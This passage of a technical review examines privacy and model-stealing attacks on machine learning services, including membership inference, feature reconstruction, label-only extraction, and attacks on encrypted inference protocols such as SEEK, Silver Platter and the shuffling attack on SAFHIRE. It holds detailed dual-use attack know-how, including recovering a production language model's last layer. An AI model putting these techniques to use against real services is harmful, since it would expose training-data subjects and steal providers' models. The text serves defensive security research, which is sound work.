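A protected output step justifies its added running time only if it stops attacks that would otherwise work, so researchers run each attack with and without the defence. For membership inference, they usually report accuracy on a test set where half the records come from the training data, so random guessing scores 50%. For feature inference, they report how far the reconstructed features are from the true ones.

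### More classes, more leakage

Shokri and colleagues attacked models that they could query but not inspect. They trained "shadow models" on their own data, so they knew which records each one had seen. They then used the shadow models' scores to train one attack model per class to predict whether a record was in the target's training data. Against classifiers trained on 10,000 retail records, median attack accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. They also found that models with more output classes give the attacker more information. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) set out to measure this effect in *Use the Spear as a Shield*.

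Xue and colleagues used shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features per customer. They clustered the customers into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes and trained a classifier on 20,000 records for each number of classes. They assumed a strong attacker who already knew half of the training records.

| Classes | Classifier's accuracy, training records | Classifier's accuracy, new records | Attack accuracy |
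|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 95.2% | 54.5% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 61.1% |
| 50 | 99.4% | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 79.7% | 76.0% |

The attack did no better than guessing with two classes and was right 76% of the time with 100. The classifier returned more scores with 100 classes, but it also had an average of only 200 training records per class, compared with 10,000 with two classes. It memorised its training records in every case but did steadily worse on new ones as the number of classes grew, and membership attacks exploit this difference. A classifier with 100 classes and plenty of data for each might therefore leak much less than this one did.

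Later results also suggest more than one cause. In *SIGuard*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran five membership attacks on unprotected models. The best attack reached 60.5% on CIFAR-10 and 82.5% on CIFAR-100, which fits the pattern. But the best attack reached 99.3% on a location dataset with 30 classes and only 77.4% on hospital records with 100 classes.

### Two feature inference attacks on five datasets

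Madabushi and colleagues ran the largest comparison of defences for released scores, testing their own order-preserving noise alongside OPE, rounding and differential privacy. As in Luo and colleagues' attack, the active party knows the whole model.

In the first attack, gradient inversion, the attacker sets the unknown features to zero, runs the model and compares its scores with the released ones. The attacker then adjusts the guess to shrink the difference and repeats this 100 or 500 times. Madabushi and colleagues describe the second attack as a generative regression network, which would learn to produce the missing features, but in the settings they list, the attacker again adjusts only the guessed features. The second attack differs mainly in that it starts from random numbers and its settings give no limits for the guesses, while gradient inversion keeps them between 0 and 1.

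The measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between a reconstructed feature and the true one. A larger error is supposed to mean better protection. The second attack gave these errors at 25% "attack strength", which is probably the share of features that the attacker has to reconstruct:

| Dataset (classes) | No defence | Rounding to one decimal | OPE | Differential privacy, ε = 0.5 | Order-preserving noise |
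|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (2) | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.264 | 1.181 | 5.498 |
| MNIST (10) | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.280 | 0.896 | 19.070 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.374 | 0.990 | 11.522 |
| Drive Diagnosis (11) | 0.139 | 0.151 | 0.381 | 1.082 | 19.250 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.140 | 0.013 | 0.329 | 0.944 | 1.693 |

On MNIST, the reconstruction error with noise is 68 times that with OPE and 21 times that with differential privacy. Differential privacy also lowered the classifier's accuracy on MNIST by 64 percentage points at 50% attack strength, while OPE and the noise left every predicted class unchanged. Madabushi and colleagues conclude that their noise increases the reconstruction error up to 30-fold over the strongest competing defence.

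### What an error of 19 means

If the features are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values usually are, an attacker who ignores the scores and guesses 0.5 for every feature has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. An error of 19.07 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 4.4 per pixel, more than four times the range. The search has diverged, and an attacker who knew the pixel range would discard the result.

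On this scale, OPE's 0.280 is also worse than answering 0.5 every time, so the attack may already have failed against OPE. If so, the attacker already learns nothing from the scores, and the 68-fold gap between 0.28 and 19 doesn't reflect a difference in privacy.

All this depends on how the features were scaled, which Madabushi and colleagues do not state in the paper, although they point to a preprocessing script. Gradient inversion limits its guesses to between 0 and 1, which suggests that the features were scaled to that range. No error could then exceed 1, but the attack's reported error on MNIST with the noise at 50% strength is 22.1. Different scaling doesn't explain this either. The same attack had an error of 0.034 without a defence, so the true features must lie inside the range or very close to it, and the largest possible error is about 1.4. The limits and the reported errors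 therefore cannot both describe the same runs.

The differential privacy results raise a further doubt about what the tables measure. With the listed settings (sensitivity 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵), the standard Gaussian mechanism adds noise with a variance of 0.94 to each score at ε = 0.5 and 0.48 at ε = 0.7. Adding the undefended error on Drive Diagnosis, 0.14, gives 1.08 and 0.62, the same as the reported errors. The match is almost as close on Adult Income and looser on the image datasets. There is no obvious reason for a feature attack's error to grow by the variance of the noise on the scores. The pattern would arise if the evaluation measured errors in the scores, or added the noise to the reconstruction. The appendix describes the gradient inversion errors as differences between reconstructed and original confidence scores. If that is what the tables contain, they mostly record how far each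 defence moved the scores.

The undefended baseline is also questionable. An attacker who returns the average MNIST image for every input has an error of about 0.07, so the undefended error of 0.062 may reflect knowledge of what digits look like more than anything learned from the scores. The attack did just as well with scores rounded to one decimal, even though rounding turns a confident ten-class prediction into a single 1 and nine zeros, which contains no more information than the label. In a separate test of PRIVEE with 5 to 25 parties, the undefended error on MNIST was between 3.8 and 5.4, about 60 to 90 times higher. Two tests with 25 parties and the same noise setting gave defended errors of 18.1 and 5.5.

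The attackers also didn't adapt to the defences. They treated the released numbers as real confidence scores and searched for features that would reproduce them. Order-preserving noise produces values above 1 and below 0, which softmax can't output, so no input could reproduce them. An attacker who knew the defence would first estimate the original scores, and the midpoint guess described earlier recovers a top score of 0.5 to within about 0.02 with 10 classes. Against OPE, the attacker could scale the ciphertexts down to the range of the scores, or ignore the magnitudes and search for features that reproduce the ranking. Madabushi and colleagues ran none of these attacks, so their experiments don't measure how well either defence protects against an attacker who knows how it works.

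### Membership attacks that need only the order

No experiment is needed to show that OPE is also weak against the single-score membership attack, which guesses "member" when the score for the record's true class is above a threshold. Raising the threshold identifies fewer members but also mislabels fewer non-members, and the trade-offs across all thresholds describe how good the attack is.

Suppose a coordinator encrypts all scores under one key, which fixes one increasing function. The attacker submits eight records:

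| Record | In the training data | Score of the true class | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.99 | 1,011 |
| B | yes | 0.97 | 990 |
| C | no | 0.95 | 975 |
| D | yes | 0.90 | 917 |
| E | no | 0.70 | 722 |
| F | yes | 0.60 | 611 |
| G | no | 0.55 | 566 |
| H | no | 0.30 | 301 |

A threshold of 0.96 on the scores, or 980 on the ciphertexts, flags two of the four members and no non-members. A threshold of 0.8 on the scores, or 800 on the ciphertexts, flags three members and one non-member. Because the encryption function is increasing, every threshold on the scores has a matching threshold on the ciphertexts, so the attacker has the same trade-offs between finding members and wrongly flagging non-members as without encryption. No order-preserving scheme can avoid this under a fixed key, however well it hides the distances between scores.

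The attacker cannot read the scores but can still find a good ciphertext threshold by using records that cannot have been in the training data, such as ones collected after the model's release. The attacker submits a few hundred of these and picks the ciphertext that only 1% of the results exceed, so the attack wrongly identifies about 1% of non-members as training records. The confidence attack in Wang and colleagues' experiments uses a separate threshold for each class, which the attacker can find in the same way.

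Ties make a small difference because a frequency-hiding scheme scrambles the order of records whose scores round to the same value. The effect is largest for an overfitted model that gives many records a score of 1.

Using a fresh key for each prediction breaks the link between ciphertexts from different queries, but whether this helps depends on the scheme. With the 2009 construction of Boldyreva and colleagues, the attacker can still estimate a six-decimal score to within about 0.002, whatever the key. The threshold attack then misses only score differences smaller than that, although these can matter when nearly all of a classifier's scores are close to 1. Ideal schemes, which reveal only order, stop the threshold attack under fresh keys, but sending plain ranks does the same with less work. The attacker then learns only the rank of the true class, which mostly shows whether the classifier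 got the record right.

Order-preserving noise is drawn anew for each query. But with 100 classes and the noise scale of 4.8 used earlier, the top score's multiplier varies by less than 1%, so a threshold on the released value would work nearly as well as one on the score.

Some attacks use more than one score or need the actual values. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) estimates how probable the observed confidence would be if the model had not been trained on a given record, so its threshold differs from record to record. OPE hinders LiRA only to the extent that the attacker can't estimate the scores.

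### SIGuard: noise inside the protocol

Secure inference does not stop someone who reads the output from inferring whether a record was in the training data. MPC protocols distort the scores by replacing softmax with rougher approximations, but this distortion is not a reliable defense. Wang and colleagues tested four of these approximations. The two accurate ones left membership inference attacks about as successful as on an unprotected model. One of the rough ones, which replaces the exponential with a function that keeps positive logits and sets negative ones to zero, raised the best attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 60.5% to 86.6%.

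The other rough approximation was no safer, even though it lowered LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 26.9%. An attacker could reverse every guess and be right 73% of the time, which is better than any of the five attacks did on the unprotected model.

SIGuard adds a defence between the logits and softmax. Three servers run it on secret shares. They split each number into three random pieces and each hold two of them, so one server alone learns nothing but any two could read everything. The noise comes from MemGuard, an earlier defence that works on unencrypted scores. It trains a stand-in for the attacker's membership classifier and searches for a change to the logits that meets three goals:

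1. The stand-in can no longer tell whether the record is a member.
2. The predicted class stays the same.
3. The scores change as little as possible.

MemGuard stops searching as soon as it succeeds, so the number of steps can leak whether a record was in the training data. Wang and colleagues found that no training record needed 160 or more steps. An attacker who works with one of the servers and counts the steps could therefore identify some non-members with certainty. To prevent this, SIGuard runs a fixed number of steps for every input. Cutting the inner search from 300 steps to 10 reduced the time on CIFAR-10 from 64 seconds to 1.1 seconds and the traffic from 301 MB to 5.4 MB.

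The slides for Wang and colleagues' conference talk give attack accuracy before and after. The first attack trains a neural network on the scores, and the second puts a threshold on their entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread:

| Dataset | Neural network attack, no defence | With SIGuard | Entropy attack, no defence | With SIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 50.3% | 56.8% | 52.0% |
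| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 54.5% | 65.1% | 53.5% |
| CH-MNIST | 77.0% | 50.9% | 70.5% | 48.9% |
| Location30 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| Texas100 | 78.0% | 53.9% | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Most of the attacks' advantage disappears, and what remains is largest for the two datasets with 100 classes. LiRA is a stronger attack than either, reaching 82.5% on the unprotected CIFAR-100 model.

On a ResNet34 image classifier, SIGuard adds 1.1 seconds to the 3.29 seconds that the rest of the prediction takes, so the customer waits a third longer. On a fast network, SIGuard took between 14% and 86% of the total time, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues' figure of around 6% for the extra overhead matches the larger models on a slow network, where the rest of the prediction takes so long that SIGuard adds relatively little.

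The servers' workload should grow quickly with the number of classes, K. At each step they find the top class through K − 1 sequential comparisons of the scores and build a K × K table of how each score responds to each logit. The table has 100 entries for 10 classes and 2.5 billion for GPT-2's vocabulary. The servers could instead find the top class with a tournament, which needs far fewer rounds, and compute the product they need directly from the scores, without the table, in work proportional to K.

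At the end, the servers send their shares to the customer, who adds them up and reads all K altered scores. SIGuard therefore has a different purpose from encrypted selection. It protects the people in the training data from the customer.

This type of noise is less certain to resist an attacker who expects it. Xue and colleagues built a similar defence without encryption, and on the 100-class shopping data it cut the attack's accuracy from 76.0% to 50.6%. When the attacker trained on scores altered in the same way, accuracy rose to 62.9%, recovering about half of the loss. Xue and colleagues count this as a failed attack. An attacker who rounded the scores to three decimals was right only 40.5% of the time, which they also count as a success for the defence, but reversing those guesses would make the attacker right 59.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues do consider reversed guesses a threat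 to SIGuard.

*Neighborhood Blending* (Zafar, 2026) reports another defence of this type, which reduces membership inference while preserving more of the model's usefulness than MemGuard does. Running it inside an MPC protocol would require rebuilding its steps from secure operations, as SIGuard does for MemGuard.

### HEbdMIA: encrypting the logits afterwards

In July 2026, Shah, Wani and colleagues published *HEbdMIA*, a defence that leaves the model unchanged and encrypts its logits homomorphically after prediction. They say this preserves the relative order of the predictions while hiding the confidence patterns that membership attacks rely on. In two experiments, it reduced the success of membership attacks by 31.0% and 27.3%, and the accuracy fell by 29.3% and 26.4%.

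These results are hard to reconcile. If the encryption preserves the order of the logits, the largest logit and the predicted class stay the same, so accuracy should not fall. Either the order does change, or "accuracy" means something other than the share of correct predictions. Shah and colleagues call the loss a controlled trade-off between privacy and usefulness, but a defence that makes a classifier wrong on a quarter more of its inputs would weaken most membership attacks even without encryption, because the scores would carry less information. PRIVEE and SIGuard keep the predicted class, so HEbdMIA, with its much lower accuracy, would have to protect privacy better than they do to be worth using.

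Who decrypts the outputs matters more than either percentage, but Shah and colleagues do not specify this in their abstract. Ordinary homomorphic ciphertexts do not preserve the order of the numbers they encrypt, so somebody has to decrypt them before anyone can use the prediction. If the customer holds the key, the customer sees the exact logits and can run any membership attack on them. If the service holds the key, it could have left the logits out of its response. The design protects against eavesdroppers in both cases, but a normal encrypted connection already does that. Shah and colleagues describe the method as lightweight, but they give no timings in the abstract to compare with SIGuard's 1.1 seconds.

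### Attacks that need only the label

Every defence so far in this section aims to leave the label intact, and the label alone supports a simple membership attack. The attacker, who knows the record's true class, guesses "member" whenever the classifier gets it right. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the accuracy of this attack is 50% plus half the gap between the classifier's accuracy on training records and on new ones. Xue and colleagues' figures for the shopping data give:

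| Classes | Guessing from the label | Neural network attack on all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.2% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 52.2% | 54.5% |
| 20 | 53.4% | 61.1% |
| 50 | 56.4% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 59.8% | 76.0% |

With 100 classes, withholding the scores cuts the attacker's advantage over guessing from 26 points to about 10. Xue and colleagues found that rounding the scores to two decimals reduced the neural network attack's accuracy to 60.0% on this data, almost the same as when the attacker sees only the label.

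Their CIFAR-100 model classified 96.1% of its training images correctly but only 50.2% of new ones, so guessing membership from whether the label is correct works 73% of the time. The neural network attack, which used all 100 scores, was only 58.7% accurate. Xue and colleagues report that their defence reduced that attack's accuracy to about 50%, but the defence doesn't change the label, so the simpler attack is still 73% accurate. SIGuard, OPE, order-preserving noise and encrypted selection also leave the label unchanged, so they don't stop the simpler attack either. For a badly overfitted model, only a change to the training can close the gap in accuracy between training images and new ones.

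A label-only attacker can also recover some of the missing score information by making more queries. The attacker submits many slightly altered copies of a record and counts how many receive the same label. A classifier's label tends to change less often for records it was trained on, so the count can substitute for the confidence score. If the true share is 90%, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 copies and about 1 point with 1,000. Rounding, adding noise to, or encrypting the scores does not prevent this attack, because it uses only the labels.

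Slow encrypted prediction hinders attacks that submit many copies of one record. In the fastest fully encrypted version that Zhang, Duan and Lu timed, each MNIST prediction takes 359 seconds, so 100 copies take about 10 hours. At SIGuard's 4.4 seconds per prediction, they take about seven minutes. A faster system therefore needs an explicit limit on queries, such as the one in HE-OFT.

Model inversion works from labels in a similar way, though it needs far more of them. The face recognition attack of Fredrikson and colleagues searches for the image with the highest score for a given name. Without scores, the attacker can start from any image that the system labels with that name, try small random changes to it, and move away from those that change the label. This leads towards the middle of the region with that label, where an image is more likely to be a typical likeness of the person. If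 each step takes 50 queries and the search takes 1,000 steps, the attacker needs 50,000 queries, which take two and a half days at 4.4 seconds each and 208 days at 359 seconds each.

This attack takes more queries when there are more classes, because the attacker first has to find an image that the system labels with the target's name. If the system assigned random photographs of strangers evenly across K names, finding one would take K queries on average. With 10,000 names, that adds 10,000 queries to the 50,000. Attacks on the scores, by contrast, get stronger as K grows.

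## Attack experiments: copying a model through an encrypted service

An ordinary customer can try to copy a model from its answers, with or without encryption. Success depends on how much each answer reveals and on the protocol, because some encrypted protocols let a dishonest customer do things that an unencrypted service would not allow.

### What one answer gives away

An attacker can copy a linear last layer with d input features from its scores on d + 1 well-chosen inputs. Each answer gives one equation per class, so the number of queries needed does not depend on the number of classes.

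Copying the two-class model from the opening example, with the logit 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, took three answers. If the service returns only the label, the customer can hold x₂ at 0 and search for the value of x₁ at which the label flips, which is −0.25. Each query halves the interval that contains the flip, so ten queries narrow a range of width 2 to 0.002. Ten more queries with x₁ at 0 find the other flip, at x₂ = 0.5. Those two points determine the line between the classes, after 20 queries instead of three. The customer still can't tell 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 from 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, because doubling the logit changes the scores but not the label.

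A ranking reveals more than a label but less than the scores. With 77 classes, the customer learns from a label only that the winner beat the 76 others, while a ranking gives the order of all 2,926 pairs of classes. Labels show the boundary between two classes only where one of them wins, so as K grows, the attacker has to spread a fixed number of queries over more boundaries. With rankings, every query gives information about every pair, so the number of queries needed should depend mostly on d and much less on K. This is a counting argument; Kanpak and colleagues measured scores and labels but did not test rankings. If it holds, order-preserving encryption and order-preserving noise protect a model with many classes much less than label-only output does.

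### Scores and labels on the same model

Kanpak and colleagues ran their extraction tests on HE-OFT's shared classification layer. The attacker is one of ten organisations. It computes each query's 768 features itself with a public language model, so it can submit any list of 768 numbers, and the encryption hides this from the server. It then fits a linear model to the labels it receives. Kanpak and colleagues measure the copy's fidelity, the share of new inputs to which it gives the same label as the original.

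| Task | Classes | Weights in the layer | Queries with scores, exact copy | Queries with labels, 90% fidelity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 4 | 3,072 | 769 | 12,000 | 16 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 10,752 | 769 | 50,000 | 65 |
| Banking77 (bank customers' questions) | 77 | 59,136 | 769 | 200,000 | 260 |

The ratios compare an exact copy with one that gets a tenth of its answers wrong, so they understate the gap for this attack. A 90% copy is also less impressive on AG-News than on Banking77, because always choosing the most common label agrees with the original model 49% of the time on AG-News and 8% of the time on Banking77.

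The number of labels follows the size of the layer. The measurements fit

Q ≈ 0.4 · K · d / ε,

where Q is the number of queries and ε is the share of inputs on which the copy still disagrees. Going from 90% to 95% fidelity therefore takes twice as many queries. Ten times as many classes take ten times as many queries, whereas an attacker with scores needs 769 at any K. For a layer with 768 features and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the formula gives about 154 million labels, though this extrapolates to about 650 times the largest K tested.

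Label-only output therefore protects a model more as the number of classes grows, and the protection grows faster than the time needed to compute an encrypted argmax. On one processor core, HE-OFT took 443 seconds per label with four classes and 1,713 seconds with 100, about a fourfold increase, while the formula's query count rose 25-fold.

The slow argmax also slows the attacker. A query that returns scores takes 2.6 seconds, so 769 queries take 33 minutes. On AG-News, a query that returns a label takes 443 seconds, so 12,000 queries take two months. Honest customers also wait 170 times longer for each answer.

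The fitted copies revealed nothing useful about the training data. Kanpak and colleagues ran a membership attack on copies made from 200,000 labels, and it scored between 0.48 and 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing.

### Setting a query limit

Up to nine of HE-OFT's ten organisations could pool the answers they receive. To keep their copy below 90% fidelity, the service would have to limit each organisation to about 1,300 queries on AG-News and about 22,000 on Banking77. The classifier with the fewest classes needs the lowest limit. An honest organisation that queried the AG-News service continuously on one core would reach its limit in under a week.

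These limits assume a fairly simple attacker. Kanpak and colleagues also tried spending half the queries on searching for boundaries, as in the two-class example, and then fitting a model to all the answers. At small budgets, this did worse than random queries. On Banking77 with 50,000 queries, it reached 67.5% fidelity, against 75.5% for random queries, because a search produces many nearly identical points. On AG-News, it overtook random queries at about 16 queries per weight.

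Stronger published attacks solve for each boundary directly from points found on it. Halving the error of a point takes one more query. A four-class layer has three independent boundaries with 768 points each, so halving the error of every point takes about 2,300 extra queries, compared with about 12,000 to go from 90% to 95% by fitting. Kanpak and colleagues did not run such an attack and acknowledge that their figures are therefore too optimistic for setting a limit.

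### The last layer of a production model

A customer of a commercial language model can't compute the features that enter the last layer. But because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of features, the model's score vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens and two features, and its weights make the third logit equal the sum of the first two. Its outputs might be (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (3, 0, 3). An attacker who collects a few of these can see that they all lie in one plane through the origin, and can infer that the model has two features without seeing the features themselves. For a real model with d features, slightly more than d complete lists of logits are enough to find d and the last layer's weights, up to an unknown linear mixing of the features.

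In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Kanpak and colleagues put the cost at a few tens of dollars. The attack read the scores of unlikely tokens through the token bias, which OpenAI has since restricted. This is strong evidence because the attack worked on a live commercial service, but it recovered only one layer, which is far from a working copy of the model.

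An encrypted service that sends the scores to the client makes this attack easier, because the client can read every score without needing a bias. If the private model were the size of GPT-2 small, with 768 features, the client could recover its last layer in this sense after about 770 tokens. Kanpak and Unat's system takes 520 seconds per token without the choosing step, so the attack would take less than five days.

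### Defences that have to read the query

A provider that can read its traffic can look for copying. Some defences test whether a customer's queries look like a systematic sweep, or give misleading answers to unusual inputs. Others make customers do extra computation when their queries look suspicious, or plant answers that identify a copy later. Kanpak and colleagues point out that all of these use the content of the query, which a server that holds only ciphertexts can't read.

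A server can add noise to its answers without reading the query, so Kanpak and colleagues tested this defense. Their server sometimes returned a random label, and a privacy budget ε controlled how often. At ε = 8, the noise changed almost nothing. At ε = 1 on AG-News, the attacker's copy still reached 77.4% fidelity after 100,000 queries, and the service's own accuracy fell to 37.2%.

The noise harms honest customers more than attackers, who can average it out over many queries. By a 2020 theorem, if each answer is wrong with probability ρ below one half, extraction takes at most 8/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many queries, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. When a quarter of the answers are wrong, 8/(1 − 2ρ)² is 32.

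The remaining option is to count the queries, which is difficult in a shared system. The server would naturally keep the count, but a corrupt server can refuse to. If decryption needs only some of the organisations, an attacker can also send its queries through different groups, each of which sees only part of the total. Kanpak and colleagues avoided this second problem by requiring all ten organisations to take part in every answer, but this means the service stops if any one of them goes offline.

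### Tampering inside a hybrid protocol

Many secure inference systems compute the linear layers under homomorphic encryption and the other steps by MPC. Between layers, the customer and the server hold secret shares of each intermediate value. Suppose the shares add up to the value modulo 100, and the number 20 is split into 57 for the customer and 63 for the server. If the customer changes its share to 62, the protocol continues with 25. The server can't detect the change, because each share looks random on its own.

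*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) attacks services that return only labels. The attacker brings the network to a tie between two classes, where a small change flips the label, then adds changes that cancel out only if a hidden value is on a certain side of a threshold. The label shows whether they cancelled. The attacker repeats the test to determine the hidden value, then calculates the weights from the hidden values.

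The attack assumes that the customer cheats and that the protocol protects only against parties who follow the rules. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, it took 45.8 queries per parameter, or about 5 × 10⁸ in total. It recovered the weights of every layer with an average error of about 0.004%, though it determined the last layer only up to constants that never affect the label. The abstract gives a looser bound of 0.03%.

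At one query per second, 5 × 10⁸ queries take 17 years. An attacker can spread them over many accounts, because the attack recovers each layer independently. Chen and Fan report no timings against a running encrypted service, so their result is clearer evidence of a gap in the protocols' security than of a practical way to steal a model. The gap matters most for deep networks, because earlier attacks that recovered a model's exact behaviour from labels worked only on single-layer models, at 20 to 50 queries per parameter. Tampering makes each layer of a deep network about as easy to recover as a single-layer model.

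Services that return scores are more exposed to model copying. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues described an attack on such services in their 2021 paper on MUSE, a protocol designed to resist it. According to Chen and Fan's comparison, the attack needs one query per n_c parameters for networks of up to ten layers, where n_c appears to be the number of classes.

MUSE and similar protocols attach a check to each share so that changes can be detected, which adds computation and traffic. Garbled circuits, or a network evaluated entirely under homomorphic encryption, remove this vulnerability because the customer never handles an intermediate value. According to Chen and Fan, shuffling the values within a layer would make the attack harder only by a constant factor.

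### A server that helps the customer

Some providers run their model on a rented server. With multikey encryption, the customer encrypts the input under one key and the provider encrypts the model under another, so both must help to decrypt a result. In *SONNI* (2025), Sperling and Kulkarni described a way around this, which they named the Silver Platter attack. The server conspires with the customer and returns the encrypted weights instead of the encrypted prediction. Because the provider must not see the prediction, it helps to decrypt the weights without knowing it.

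The customer gets the model's exact weights. With 1,024 weights in each ciphertext, copying a model with 32,768 weights takes 32 answers. Sperling and Kulkarni argue that this attack works but did not run it, though it needs only operations that the server already performs. Because of the same weakness, Kanpak and colleagues had to assume an honest server.

In the proposed remedy, SONNI, the provider hides test numbers at secret positions among the customer's inputs and asks the server to apply a secret function to them. The customer must return a hash of the test results, and the provider releases the last piece needed to read the prediction only if the hash is correct. A server that swaps in weights doesn't know which positions hold the tests. If a ciphertext holds d ordinary values and m tests, the chance of stealing k weights undetected is at most about (d/(d + m))^k.

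With two test positions out of 1,024, which use 0.2% of the capacity, the chance of stealing all 32,768 weights undetected is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸. By the formula, a thief could still take 100 weights undetected 82% of the time. Reserving half of the positions for tests cuts the chance of stealing even ten weights undetected to about 0.09%, but halves the capacity. Sperling and Kulkarni give no running times, and their worked example is a single linear layer, so the overhead for a deep network is unknown.

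A server and customers who collude can also recover the key while following the protocol. Decrypted CKKS results carry an error that depends on the key, so HE-OFT's organisations each add random noise during decryption. If one of them keeps submitting the same query, the noise averages out. With the server's copy of the ciphertext, the colluding parties can then compute the shared key and read the whole encrypted layer. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that this takes about 500,000 repetitions at the settings they measured, not far above the 200,000 labels in their Banking77 test. They recommend rejecting repeated queries and adding much more noise, which by their formula raises the number of repetitions needed to roughly 10¹⁷.

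### Shuffling the values

In another hybrid design, the server computes each linear layer under encryption, and the customer decrypts the result, applies the nonlinear step and encrypts it again. This is fast, but the customer sees the network's intermediate values. SAFHIRE, a system published in 2025, secretly shuffles those values before returning them. Its designers argued that the shuffle and the noise left by encryption together provide differential privacy.

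*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, September 2026) showed that shuffling the values and adding noise does not keep the model confidential. Suppose the true values are 3, −1 and 2, and the customer receives 2.1, 3.2 and −0.9. The noise must be small enough for rounding to give the right numbers, or decryption would fail. The customer can therefore round to 2, 3 and −1, then sort to get −1, 2 and 3, which is the same result for any shuffle. The differential privacy argument does not rule this out, because it limits how well someone can distinguish two inputs to the same model, whereas a copier wants to distinguish two models.

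Kim and Lee assume that the customer may send any input, which SAFHIRE's threat model allows. For a layer with d inputs, d + 1 queries recover the sorted values of each column of weights, meaning the weights applied to one input. If the layer has constants, they are mixed in with the weights. Kim and Lee ran the attack through the encryption software that SAFHIRE uses, on a ResNet-20 with 21 layers and 270,000 parameters. It took 5,712 queries and made no errors, even with a new shuffle for every query. In simulations without encryption, it also worked on networks with up to 86 million parameters.

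The attacker learns which numbers each column contains but not their order, which is less than a full copy but enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee told 20 separately trained ResNet-20 models apart without error, and matched all 15 fine-tuned versions to their parent models. They also used the stolen values to help train an imitation, which raised its accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points. But values from an unrelated model helped almost as much, so the gain is weak evidence that the stolen values help copy a particular model. SAFHIRE leaves its last layer unshuffled so that the customer can find the top class, and this lets the customer recover that layer's weights exactly, apart from the order of the features.

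Adding more noise stopped the attack only at a level that also reduced accuracy considerably. At 100 times the noise level that exact decryption allows, ResNet-20's accuracy was still 82.2%, but the attack identified all 20 models. At 1,000 times that level, the attack did no better than chance, but accuracy fell to 59.0%.

The attack does not break every system that shuffles. Kim and Lee's analysis finds that STIP, Centaur and PermLLM don't meet the conditions for the attack, although their introduction groups these three with SAFHIRE. To protect SAFHIRE, they suggest requiring proofs that inputs are valid, masking the values with a secret linear transformation, dividing the work between servers that don't collude, or keeping the whole computation encrypted on the server.

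### For and against returning only the label

The strongest evidence for label-only output comes from small linear layers, where Kanpak and colleagues found that it multiplied the queries by between 16 and 260. It also removes the lists of scores on which the 2024 attack on production models relied. Its value for larger models depends on what the attacker wants. Chen and Fan compared the attacks on ordinary services published by 2022:

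| Service returns | Attacker gets | Deepest network | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | The same output for every input | 4 layers | 0.5 to 200 |
| Labels | The same output for every input | 1 layer | 20 to 50 |
| Labels | Similar outputs on typical inputs | Any | Under 1 |

Making an exact copy of a model is much harder with labels, and attacks that do this for deep networks are recent. Kanpak and colleagues cite two, by Chen, Dong and colleagues in 2024 and by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues in 2025. The second attack's running time grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the network. Most of the work in both attacks is on hidden layers. The shared layer in HE-OFT has no hidden layers, so the difficulty of these attacks offers little assurance that it is safe from copying.

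A competitor who only wants a classifier that works about as well has a much easier task. The attacker sends ordinary inputs and trains a substitute on the labels the service returns. Networks routinely learn from fewer labelled examples than they have parameters, so this can take less than one query per parameter. Withholding the scores slows the attacker somewhat, because a list of scores contains more information than a label, but the service can't withhold the labels, since customers pay for them. The same applies to a language model, where each chosen token is a label and an attacker can train an imitation on the text.
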